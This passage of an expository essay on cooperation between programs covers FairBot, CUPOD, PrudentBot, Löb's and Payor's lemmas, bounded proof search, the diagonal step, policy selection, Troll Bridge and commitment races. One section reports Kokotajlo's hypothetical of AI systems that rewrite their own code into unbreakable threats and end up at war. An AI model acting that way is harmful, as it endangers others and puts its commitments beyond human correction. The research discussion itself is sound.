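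The real threshold depends on the proof system. The argument requires the system to reason about its own proofs, so Critch and colleagues assume that, for some constant e, the validity of any k-character proof can itself be proved in at most e × k characters. A less efficient system has a larger e and needs a larger budget. They leave computing the proof lengths that particular pairs of programs need as an open problem.

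Search time is another difficulty. The paper's sample code tries strings made from 100 different characters, so there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters alone, far more than any computer could try. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a program could try the most promising proofs first. If both programs begin with the known proof of mutual cooperation, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

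This matters to a small agent because checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, while finding one by trial and error takes exponentially longer. A practical FairBot could try a short list of likely proofs and defect if none worked. It would miss some chances to cooperate, but nobody could exploit it. The proof has to match the details of both programs, so the more freedom the programmers have, the harder it is to prepare a list in advance. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots could cooperate on an ordinary computer using existing proof software.

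### When one budget is much larger

The two budgets don't have to be equal. Suppose both agents are FairBots, the small one with budget m and the large one with a much larger budget n. If a proof that both cooperate fits within m with c characters to spare, it also fits within n, so both cooperate. The large agent's extra budget affects the argument only in that the proof has to mention the number n.

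With the same illustrative figures, suppose the small agent has a budget of a million characters and the large one a trillion. These two numbers have 20 digits in total, so the proof takes 12,000 characters. If the large agent's budget were a trillion times larger, the proof would need only 1,200 more characters.

Critch proved a general result about programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof, within a length budget, that the opponent cooperates, and whose budgets increase with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if both budgets are above a certain threshold, however unequal the budgets are. The budgets must increase because a proof about a program has to describe that program, and no fixed budget is enough to describe every possible opponent.

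The small agent's budget therefore has to cover the general argument, the digits of the two budgets, and enough of the large agent's code to establish which rule that agent follows. It doesn't have to cover what the large agent computes while following the rule.

Critch's theorem applies to a large agent that cooperates once it finds a short proof. For other large agents, we have to infer the outcome from how the argument works. The small agent can predict a large FairBot because a short proof determines FairBot's move, however many other results its search might contain.

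Now suppose that the large agent finds the same short proof but decides only after simulating the small agent. A short proof of cooperation no longer guarantees that the large agent will cooperate, so the first line of the derivation fails. If the large agent plays the best response, the small agent can prove in a few steps that the large agent will defect. If the large agent uses a more complicated rule, the small agent may have to predict the result of the whole search, which could take as long as the search itself. In both cases, the small agent has no proof of cooperation, so it defects.

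Simulating the small agent would not prevent cooperation if the large agent then copied its move. The small agent could prove that the large one will cooperate if and only if the small one does. A proof that the large agent cooperates would make the small agent cooperate, and therefore the large one too, so Löb's theorem applies again. The large agent can do any amount of computation and remain predictable, as long as the small agent can tell from a short piece of code that the results won't lead the large one to defect.

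### Looking for proof of defection

FairBot seems suspicious, since it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues compare it with a program that seems friendlier, which they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD searches for a proof that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one within its search limit and cooperates otherwise. CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only when its opponent will defect.

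Yet two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other. Each defects if it can prove that the other will, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Oesterheld explained this to Filan by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with the labels A and B. Two programs that choose A if they can prove that the other chooses A will both choose A, whether A stands for cooperating or defecting.

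| | Budget too small for the proof | Budget large enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Two FairBots** | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| **Two CUPODs** | Both cooperate | Both defect |

These results surprise even specialists. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what two FairBots would do, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

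A program designed to avoid exploitation can also cause its opponent to defect. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Two such programs with large proof-search budgets defect against each other.

They see a lesson for companies and governments. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure it will defect. If they open their internal workings to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and both may then defect. An institution that expects to become more transparent should therefore first adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating once it knows the other side will.

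Two institutions with this policy could inspect each other, attach the records, and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Unlike a contract, the statement would not need to be enforced. Each side would read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and cooperate too. The argument is circular, but so is the valid argument that two FairBots will cooperate. Whether it also works for institutions depends on how reliably their staff follow the policy, which no theorem can guarantee.

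Critch and colleagues don't know what happens when a FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same budget. FairBot can't cooperate while CUPOD defects, because FairBot is never exploited. They conjecture that both searches fail, so that FairBot defects and gets 4 while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that one program's search fails and that the other program can't prove this.

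The outcome seems easier to work out when one agent's proof budget is vastly larger than the other's. The argument uses a known result in logic that a consistent system of this kind has no short proof that a very long search through its own proofs will find no contradiction. Suppose the large agent is a FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the small one will cooperate, and the small agent is a CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a short proof that the large one will defect. A proof that the large agent will defect would show that its search fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so that search would succeed if the system were inconsistent. A short proof that the search fails would therefore also prove that it finds no contradiction, and a consistent system has no such short proof. The small agent finds no proof of defection, so it cooperates. With a big enough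 budget, the large agent can write out the small agent's whole run as a proof that it cooperates, so the large agent cooperates too.

If the small agent is the FairBot and the large one is the CUPOD, the same reasoning leads to mutual defection. The small agent can't prove that the large one's search for a proof of defection will fail, so it defects. The large agent proves this and defects as well. Both results are inferences, not theorems from the paper. They suggest that it matters more for the large agent to have FairBot's rule than for the small one to have it.

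### How FairBot rewards legible reasoning

A program that would cooperate with FairBot may have code so complicated that FairBot can't prove this within its proof-search limit. FairBot then defects, and the program gets 0 for cooperating when it would have gotten 1 by defecting. If its owner rewrote the code so that FairBot could follow it, the program would get 3. FairBot therefore rewards cooperation only when the reasoning behind it is legible, meaning short and simple enough for FairBot to follow.

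FairBot also cooperates with the broad class of programs in Critch's general theorem, which themselves reward legible cooperation. Critch and colleagues suggest that a few FairBots could therefore push a whole population of programs toward being easy to read, but the conditions for this are an open problem.

A small FairBot cooperates with a large agent only if it can prove, within its own budget, that the large agent will cooperate. If the large agent's reasons for cooperating took a billion steps to state, the small agent would defect, however good those reasons were. The large agent would do better with a cruder reason that takes a hundred steps.

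The opponent doesn't have to be completely predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two of these programs play each other with large budgets and q of at least 0.5, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% for q = 0.95.

### Payor's lemma

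A lemma by James Payor leads to cooperation by a shorter route. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Payor's lemma is:

*If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.*

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives the formula an everyday meaning. A group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if proving that it will cooperate guarantees that it will. This is the statement □x → x. The lemma's condition is that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The whole proof takes six lines:

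1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the lemma's condition.
4. □x → x. From lines 2 and 3, the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). The first four lines are a proof of this, so the group is provably trustworthy.
6. x. From lines 5 and 3, the group cooperates.

The first line is true because an "if" statement with a true second half is always true. The proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence like Ψ. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, an argument that first proves Löb's theorem takes around 18 lines, and this proof takes about a third as many.

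Payor's lemma requires somewhat different programs. Each member of the group cooperates if it finds a proof that the group is trustworthy, rather than a proof that the others will cooperate. FairBot's approach also works in a group of three, but the proof has to track what the first agent can prove about what the second can prove about the third. Payor's approach treats the group as a whole, so the argument doesn't become more deeply nested as the group grows.

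The simpler argument should also suit a small agent better. But the comparison is in lines of logic, while a small agent's budget is measured in characters, including those needed to describe the other programs. The savings could therefore be less than two-thirds.

### When different cooperative programs meet

Designers who work separately may choose different programs that each cooperate with their own kind but defect against one another. In his note on compatibility, Oesterheld shows that the main designs mostly avoid this problem. Three of them all cooperate with one another: FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Each pair of these is also a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. The program that compares texts defects against all three.

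The proof that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other is short. Let F mean that FairBot cooperates, E that the ε-grounded program cooperates, and □E that PA proves E. FairBot's rule gives □E → F. The ε-grounded program either cooperates anyway or copies FairBot, so F → E. Together these give □E → E, so PA proves E by Löb's theorem. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded program therefore cooperates too.

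The programs don't have to use the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot whose axioms include the consistency of PA cooperates with one whose axioms include the *inconsistency* of PA. It's enough for both systems to contain a common system that can carry out the argument.

But the results have limits. Oesterheld's note mostly ignores budgets and assumes that the programs can search all proofs. Critch and colleagues think it's unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to produce a limited-budget version of every such program. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow and cautious FairBots. Any program of the kind they study that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with the FairBots past some point in the series.

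The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one obvious outcome to aim for. In games with several good outcomes, proof-based programs still have to agree on which one to pursue, and Barasz and colleagues regard this problem as unsolved. For example, two agents couldn't use FairBot's method to decide how to divide $10.

### Opponents that cooperate with everyone

Like the ε-grounded version, FairBot cooperates even with an unconditional cooperator that it could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out, and who would rather stay home than infect others. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make the person much sicker. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting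 friends.

Oesterheld warns that such an opponent may be part of a larger strategy. This warning matters only when someone designed the opponent, so it doesn't apply to viruses.

Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot to exploit such opponents. It cooperates if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against a program that always defects.

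An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. FairBot and other copies of PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot and these opponents cooperate with each other. No opponent can exploit PrudentBot, because it still cooperates only when it can prove that the opponent will cooperate.

PrudentBot runs its second test in PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. PA alone isn't enough for this, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would find such a proof.

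Barasz and colleagues prove that no program in the class they study can tell FairBot from an unconditional cooperator by looking only at how each treats the program itself. If a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. The program has then proved the same thing about FairBot's move as about the unconditional cooperator's, so it must treat them alike. To distinguish them, a program such as PrudentBot has to consider how they behave toward another program.

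The ε-grounded FairBot can fail PrudentBot's second test because it cooperates with probability ε even against an unconditional defector. Oesterheld therefore uses a version of PrudentBot that only requires a proof that the other program defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.99.

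PrudentBot is more demanding than FairBot, but a small agent may still be able to predict it because it cooperates only when it finds the proofs it needs. However, in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a version with limited proof search as an open problem. If such a version exists, a small agent that cooperates without checking would get 0 against a large PrudentBot, while a small FairBot could get 3.

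### Agents too complicated for proofs

Oesterheld told Filan that he really likes the proof-based approach but wonders which programs one can prove anything about in practice. This is especially a concern for large neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually. Even the shortest proof of what such a network will do may not be much shorter than the computation itself.

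Filan suggested that the proofs stand for well-founded beliefs, and that something like Löb's theorem might hold for these too. Oesterheld agreed with this reading but called it more metaphorical. Critch and colleagues make the idea more precise by listing what their theorems require of an agent:

- It can represent numbers and computable functions.
- It can derive beliefs from other beliefs.
- It can reason about these derivations and what they cost in time or space.

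They argue that any highly general reasoner would benefit from these abilities, so their results may extend to agents that don't use formal logic. This is plausible, but such agents would lose the guarantee against exploitation, because beliefs can be false in a way that proofs in a sound system can't. An agent that cooperates when it believes its opponent will, and is right 90% of the time, gets an average of 2.7 when it cooperates, much better than the 1 from mutual defection. But an opponent that learned how to make the agent falsely believe it will cooperate could defect and get 4 every time.

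Replacing proofs with probabilities also creates a mathematical problem, because Löb's theorem fails in theories where an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities (*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*). Payor's lemma needs weaker assumptions, so it is more likely to hold in such theories. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a probabilistic version, although its author had not yet confirmed that the assumptions are reasonable.

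A small agent may only need to understand the part of the large agent's code that determines its move. Suppose the large agent contains a neural network, but also a short program that makes it cooperate once it finds a certain proof. If the network can't override that program, the small agent can ignore the network. If the network makes the final decision, there is probably no short proof that the large agent will cooperate.

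## How a large agent can limit its own reasoning

If a large agent's move may depend on anything it works out, a small partner has no short proof about what it will do. The large agent could stop thinking early in every situation, but it would then lose its advantage even where long thought does no harm. Two proposals are meant to be more selective. Nesov's diagonal step prevents the agent from working out one particular fact until it has decided. Policy selection, which Abram Demski proposed in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), lets the agent find out anything it likes but has it choose beforehand how to use what it finds.

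### Hiding a decision from oneself

The diagonal step comes from the halting problem, where a program defeats any predictor by doing the opposite of what it predicts. Nesov noticed that an agent can do the same to a more limited predictor if it has enough computing power to work out what the predictor would conclude. A predictor that outputs only what it can soundly prove then makes no prediction about the agent's move, rather than a wrong one, because the agent would make any such prediction false.

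An agent may even want to do this to itself. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives an example in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and has full access to its own code. It looks for proofs of what each action pays, and it ought to take the $10. But it may reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then PA also proves that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore that "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". This statement is true only because its first half is false.
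3. The agent finds this proof, compares $5 with nothing, and takes the $5.

So a proof that the agent takes the $5 would make it take the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the $5, and it does. This happens only if the agent's search finds the worthless statement about the $10 before the useful one, and the agent can prove that it finds them in that order.

With the diagonal step, the agent first checks, for each action, whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If so, it takes the action at once. A proof that it takes the $5 would now make it take the $10, so the third line of the argument fails. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent never finds a proof that it won't take some action, so it never has to act on one. Researchers call this step "playing chicken with the universe".

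The agent needs an oracle to find out whether PA proves something at all. Nesov also describes a version for ordinary programs, which act against any prediction of their own move that they find within a fixed number of steps. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the proofs that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000 are each at most 500 characters long. If an equally short proof showed that one-boxing pays nothing, the agent could combine it with the true proof about one-boxing to prove that it doesn't one-box. The combined proof would be a little over 1,000 characters long. An agent that checks for such predictions in proofs up to that length would find this one and one-box, which is impossible if its axioms are sound. So no misleading proof of 500 characters or fewer exists, and the agent decides using the true ones.

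The commenter endoself pointed out that the length of the guarded search is part of the agent's code, so extending the search might also lengthen the proofs it has to cover. Nesov agreed that this could happen with some agents. The method needs an upper limit on the length of the useful proofs that still holds after the designer extends the search.

Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents, something like the diagonal step is unavoidable. These agents have an oracle and check possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order. They are guaranteed to choose the best action only if the order starts by checking, for every action, a payoff at least as high as any the agent could get. The agent could prove that an inferior action yields such a payoff only if it could also prove that it won't take that action, so this order has the same effect as playing chicken. The paper still calls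 the method unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the step.

### Keeping the weak predictor's forecast out of reach

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that made everything about itself unpredictable would lose the chance to cooperate. The diagonal step can avoid this because it makes only unconditional statements, such as "I cooperate", unprovable. The conditional "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates" can stay provable, because its proof assumes the agent's move and doesn't have to establish it. For example, if the partner's code copies the agent's move, the conditional follows directly from the code.

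In "agent simulates predictor", hiding its own move isn't enough for the large agent, because knowing the predictor's forecast is what harms it. Nesov therefore suggests applying the diagonal step to the forecast. The weak predictor searches for a proof that the agent will take one box, and expects two-boxing if it finds none. The agent adds a rule to its own code that makes it take both boxes if it finds within M steps that the predictor expects one-boxing.

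Suppose the agent proved within M steps that the predictor expects it to take one box. The predictor expects this only when it has proved it, so the agent would take one box. But the agent's rule would make it take both. This contradiction can't occur if both players' proofs are sound, so the agent finds no such proof within M steps. It can still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor expects it to do so. It then takes one box immediately, and its reasoning is so short that the predictor may be able to follow all of it.

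Wei Dai objected that the agent must find out the forecast anyway. If the predictor expects one-boxing, a record of its run proves this, and an agent that lists all proofs up to a sufficient length will find that record. The diagonal step could prevent this only by stopping the predictor from expecting one-boxing, which would defeat the purpose. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, and that the agent decides before it has taken enough steps to simulate the predictor.

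For example, suppose the predictor runs for a million steps, the agent could run for a trillion, and M is 10,000. The record of the predictor's run is then far too long for the agent to reach before it stops. A cleverer proof might still reveal the forecast in a few hundred steps, so the agent also needs the diagonal step, which is meant to rule out such proofs. The diagonal step would not be enough on its own, because without the early stop the agent could still take all trillion steps.

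Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no complete answer, but suggested that an agent might treat facts in general this way, wherever it can keep their conditional versions provable. If an agent can't predict an event unconditionally but can predict it given its own choice, then in a sense it controls the event, and an agent usually benefits from controlling more.

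All this is still a sketch. Nesov lists as open problems how to prove formally that the agent and the predictor both settle on one-boxing, and what happens if an agent makes its opponent "unpredictable" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody has shown that the agent finds the conditional statement within M steps, or that the predictor has enough budget to prove what the agent will do.

A designer who knows the predictor's budget could perhaps choose a suitable M. It's harder to build an agent that works out for itself when to stop. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, prompted a discussion of an agent that reasons in PA and faces a predictor that also assumes PA's consistency. If the agent always stopped very early, it could argue that one-boxing now would have a short proof, which the predictor would find, and it would get the $1,000,000. But if it should stop early only when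 stopping helps, it needs a moment early enough to prove that the predictor can still follow it, and late enough to verify that the predictor's search produces no false results. The bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any such moment exists. An agent that weighs probabilities has a better chance of finding one.

### Choosing a rule before thinking hard

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves these probabilities as it runs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price each day is the algorithm's current probability for the statement. The algorithm is a logical inductor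 if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a finite amount can make unlimited profits. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a computer can run such an algorithm. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade, so the algorithm merges more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

Suppose the large agent has time to run its market until day 1,000,000. If it took whichever action then had the highest expected payoff, it would already know the weak predictor's forecast and would take both boxes. Under policy selection, the agent pauses on a much earlier day, f(n), which might be the logarithm of n. In base 2, that is about day 20. It uses that day's prices to choose a rule, which is a program that takes the final prices as input and outputs an action. It then runs the market to day 1,000,000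 and does what the rule says. With m = f(n), the agent chooses the rule p with the highest value of

E_m(payoff | the agent follows p),

the payoff it expects on day m if it follows that rule.

The agent learns how well different rules work by occasionally trying one at random. *Predictable Exploration* explains why other players should be able to foresee these experiments. If an agent that normally takes both boxes tries one-boxing at moments the predictor can't foresee, it will find the box empty every time and conclude that one-boxing is the worse choice. In policy selection, a player with more computing time can predict the experiments even though the early market can't, so the agent learns what happens when others expect it to follow a rule.

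If the weak predictor runs its own market until day 1,000, it can repeat everything the agent did up to day 20, including the choice of a rule, but it can't follow the agent to day 1,000,000. On day 20, the agent doesn't yet know the forecast. It expects a full box if it adopts the rule "take one box, whatever I find out later" and an empty one if it adopts a rule that leads to two-boxing, so it adopts the one-boxing rule. The predictor repeats this choice and fills the box. By day 1,000,000, the agent knows that the box is full, but it follows its rule and still takes only one box.

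The formal model with PA and ZFC seemed to need a chooser with stronger axioms as well as a shorter search. In the version with logical inductors, only computing time matters, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. The inductor also goes through a stage when it has reason to trust the predictor but doesn't yet know what the predictor will say. An agent limited to proofs probably lacks this stage.

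Demski also considers a predictor that fills the box if it predicts at least a 95% chance of one-boxing. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. An agent that takes one box 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise averages $1,000,050, because it gets an extra $1,000 in one case out of 20. The early market will therefore choose a rule that one-boxes with a probability just above 95%.

This assumes a very exact predictor. A rule that one-boxes 95.1% of the time gains $49 on average over one that always one-boxes, which isn't worth it if the lower probability raises the risk of an empty box by more than about 1 in 20,000. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, each percentage point of two-boxing costs the agent $10,000 and brings in $10, so the best rule is to always one-box.

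### What to expect in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Demski is much less certain about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but thinks the agent might settle on a rule called NicerBot. On the final day, NicerBot takes its probability that the other player will cooperate, adds a small amount ε, and cooperates with the resulting probability. When two such agents play, each keeps going slightly above the other until both always cooperate, whereas without ε they could remain at any shared probability, including zero.

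NicerBot gives its partner a reason to cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability p, NicerBot cooperates with probability p + ε, up to a maximum of 1. The partner gets 3 when NicerBot cooperates, plus 1 when it defects itself, for an average of

3(p + ε) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p + 3ε.

The partner's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of cooperating, until p reaches 1 − ε, where the payoff is 3 + ε. Beyond that point, NicerBot already always cooperates, so the partner only loses by cooperating more. If ε is 0.01, the partner does best by cooperating 99% of the time, for a payoff of 3.01. Two NicerBots are therefore not quite in equilibrium, but Demski thinks it plausible that play would stay close to full cooperation.

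More ambitious opponents are a bigger problem. An opponent that understands how the large agent learns could defect against NicerBot and cooperate only when the large agent tries a more generous rule, one that cooperates much more often than its partner does. The large agent would then learn to use the generous rule. Some simpler agents would defect too, including those that use a logical inductor to choose single moves.

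A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* suggested comparing these rules with the diagonal step by whether they link the agent's move to the results of its computations. Responding to a result creates a link, while acting against it breaks the link. The diagonal step breaks every link it can, which may include the link to the short piece of reasoning that lets a partner predict cooperation. A well-chosen rule would keep that link in the Prisoner's Dilemma and break it in Matching Pennies, where a predictable agent loses.

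### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on a problem that the mathematician Sam Eisenstat worked out. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for going through the stream instead. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments, leaving the agent with 0, but lets the agent cross safely if it decided to cross.

The early market can nevertheless reach the opposite conclusion:

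1. Suppose it has a proof that crossing leads to 0.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. Its chosen rule wouldn't have told it to, since the stream pays 5, so the crossing must be an experiment.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to 0.

A proof that crossing leads to 0 would thus make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent then crosses only in experiments, and the troll blows up the bridge each time. Choosing the rule earlier only delays this, because as long as f(n) keeps growing, the early market will eventually be advanced enough to find the argument.

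*Troll Bridge*, a fuller account of the problem, describes an agent that may cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, then one day find the proof and never willingly cross again. A small loss deters a probabilistic agent as effectively as a large one, because the agent is certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. Even if staying put is worth 0 and the explosion means a loss of only 0.000001, the agent refuses a crossing worth 10.

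One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. In a version where the troll punishes unsound logic, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It must therefore have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was that nobody chooses chess moves this way. A player who assumed that any unusual move would show they had gone mad, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, would reject good moves without examining them.

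The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the proof works for policy selection, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth strongly favored crossing. Demski answered that this trader would lose all its wealth in a market where a statement's price jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it, but that the argument might fail if the price only moves quickly toward $1. Demski had not checked the proof in detail.

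Nesov's method has the same problem, because the troll can also punish a crossing that results from the diagonal step. An agent needs that step, or random experiments, to avoid the $5 and $10 trap, but either one makes it vulnerable to the troll's argument. *Troll Bridge* offers no solution. A later attempt, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, would let an agent's estimate of what an action would bring about differ from what it expects given that it takes the action, but only in some hypothetical cases. It does not yet construct such an agent.

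The same problem could arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the partner cooperates if the large agent has decided to cooperate, but defects if the large agent defects or is only experimenting. The large agent then gets 3 if it decides to cooperate, 1 if it defects, and 0 if it cooperates as an experiment. These payoffs are in the same order as those at the bridge, so the large agent could talk itself out of cooperating with a partner that would have cooperated in return.

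### When to choose the rule

Even without a troll, the results for policy selection describe only what happens as n grows without limit, so they don't guarantee that the market's beliefs are sensible on day 20. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski wrote that the theory of logical inductors gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs after a short time. At that stage, the market might choose a rule that ignores the forecast, or one that gives the money away. It can put off the decision by choosing the rule "think longer, then decide", but only if it already recognizes how poor its beliefs are.

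If the agent waits too long, it learns the facts it should have ignored. Demski illustrates the trade-off with a bet on a digit of pi. If the digit is odd, a predictor that has seen the digit pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid $1 had the digit been even. An agent that doesn't know the digit expects to gain 50 cents by adopting a rule of paying. An agent that already knows the digit is even would only lose $1 by paying. Policy selection adopts the rule of paying as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute. To cover easier digits, the agent has to choose its rule even earlier, with worse beliefs.

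Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for problems of this kind at the very start and decide what to do as soon as it recognizes one. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize them. Richard Ngo later proposed choosing the moment by the same method. The agent would first run its market to day f(f(n)), then use those beliefs to decide how to use the market of day f(n) to choose a rule for day n. In the example, the agent would use the market of day 4 to decide how to make the choice with the market of day 20.

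Demski preferred to find a way to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, because its early beliefs haven't ruled them out, while one that considers too much may miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto, who had worked with extra layers like Ngo's, added that such layers give the agent more protection from harmful knowledge but make it depend on sillier early decisions. According to Soto, the general problem has no solution, because an agent can't know which information to avoid unless it has already thought hard about it or happens to start with the right beliefs.

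I find Soto's argument against a universal formula convincing, but it doesn't rule out choices that suit particular partners. A large agent that knows roughly how much its partner can compute should choose its rule within a definite range, late enough to have reasonable beliefs and early enough for the partner to repeat the choice. This range narrows as the partner gets smaller, and it may be empty for a very small partner.

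The agent must also keep following the rule after choosing it. A clever rule could tell it to examine other rules and imitate the best one, but an early market might not choose such a rule. An agent that could keep reconsidering its rule without losing the benefit of having chosen early would be better, but Demski doubted that policy selection would lead to one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some results on the conditions under which agents of this general type keep their own decision procedures over time.

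### Commitment races

An agent that settles on a rule before its opponent can force the opponent to adapt, as the person who wrote 9 did in the bargaining game. If both players can choose rules early, each may therefore try to choose first. A large agent can use policy selection to do this. If it adopts the rule "write 9" on day 20, and the small agent can reproduce that choice, the small agent's best response is to write 1. So limiting its reasoning in this way doesn't necessarily make the large agent a fairer partner.

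Daniel Kokotajlo gave this contest its usual name in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that an agent that chooses only by expected consequences will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a threat that it has learned about and believes. Two such agents therefore each want to commit before learning of the other's commitment. An agent counts as moving first if it commits before it has thought enough to know what the other will do, regardless of which one commits earlier in time.

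Suppose two agents of equal power are dividing $10, and each can either commit to taking $9 without looking at the other's choice or wait and adapt to it. If one commits and the other waits, the first gets $9 and the second gets $1. If both wait, they split the money equally. If both commit, they get nothing. Let s be the probability that the other agent waits. Committing then earns 9s on average, and waiting earns 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s, so committing is better whenever s is above 1/5. An agent that thinks the other is 25% likely to wait will therefore commit, and if both think so, both commit and get nothing.

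This can happen even when both agents mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a short while and then each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair share, so a demand that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Kokotajlo concedes that people rarely fight this way, but argues that AI systems might, because they can make unbreakable commitments by changing their own code, while hardly anyone can make a commitment that binding. Their threats could also be far more destructive, and they may care less about their reputations.

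Kokotajlo argues that even if intelligent agents foresaw the disaster, they would weigh the benefit of further thought against the benefit of committing first, and the second would push them to commit sooner than is good for the group. Demski's 2019 post describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a rule for every situation is also harder than choosing a single move, and the agents leave themselves less time to do it.

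Two agents also cannot easily coordinate by each ignoring what it knows. Each would have to guess what the other believes after doing the same, and that guess would require the knowledge it has set aside. Demski suspects that to reach a good outcome, agents need to learn about each other by playing repeatedly or imagining repeated play. But repeated play has many possible outcomes, some very bad.

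*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) initially proposed that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure from others by refusing to simulate them until it had committed itself. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, which left the weaker claim that the method could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

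The danger of committing early depends heavily on the game. In Chicken or the bargaining game, a player who commits early gains at the other's expense, but if both commit aggressively, they get the worst result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that commit early to a rule such as FairBot's don't clash, whichever commits first. The race to commit first returns if one of them tries to get more than 3, for instance by demanding that the other cooperate more often than it does itself. A large agent that wants only mutual cooperation therefore has much less reason to hurry.

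### What the agent can safely learn

An agent that uses policy selection can learn anything, provided that its rule specifies how each finding will affect its move. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that an agent should use as much information as possible before it chooses a rule, except information that the other player's prediction doesn't hold fixed.

The post's example is another bet, in which the agent receives $2 if a bit is 1, but only if it would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. Before choosing its rule, the agent may look at a different bit, which matches the one in the bet 75% of the time. If it doesn't look, it should agree to pay, and it gains 50 cents on average. If it looks and sees a 1, agreeing to pay is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, agreeing is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. The two cases are equally likely, so an agent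 that looks gains 62.5 cents on average.

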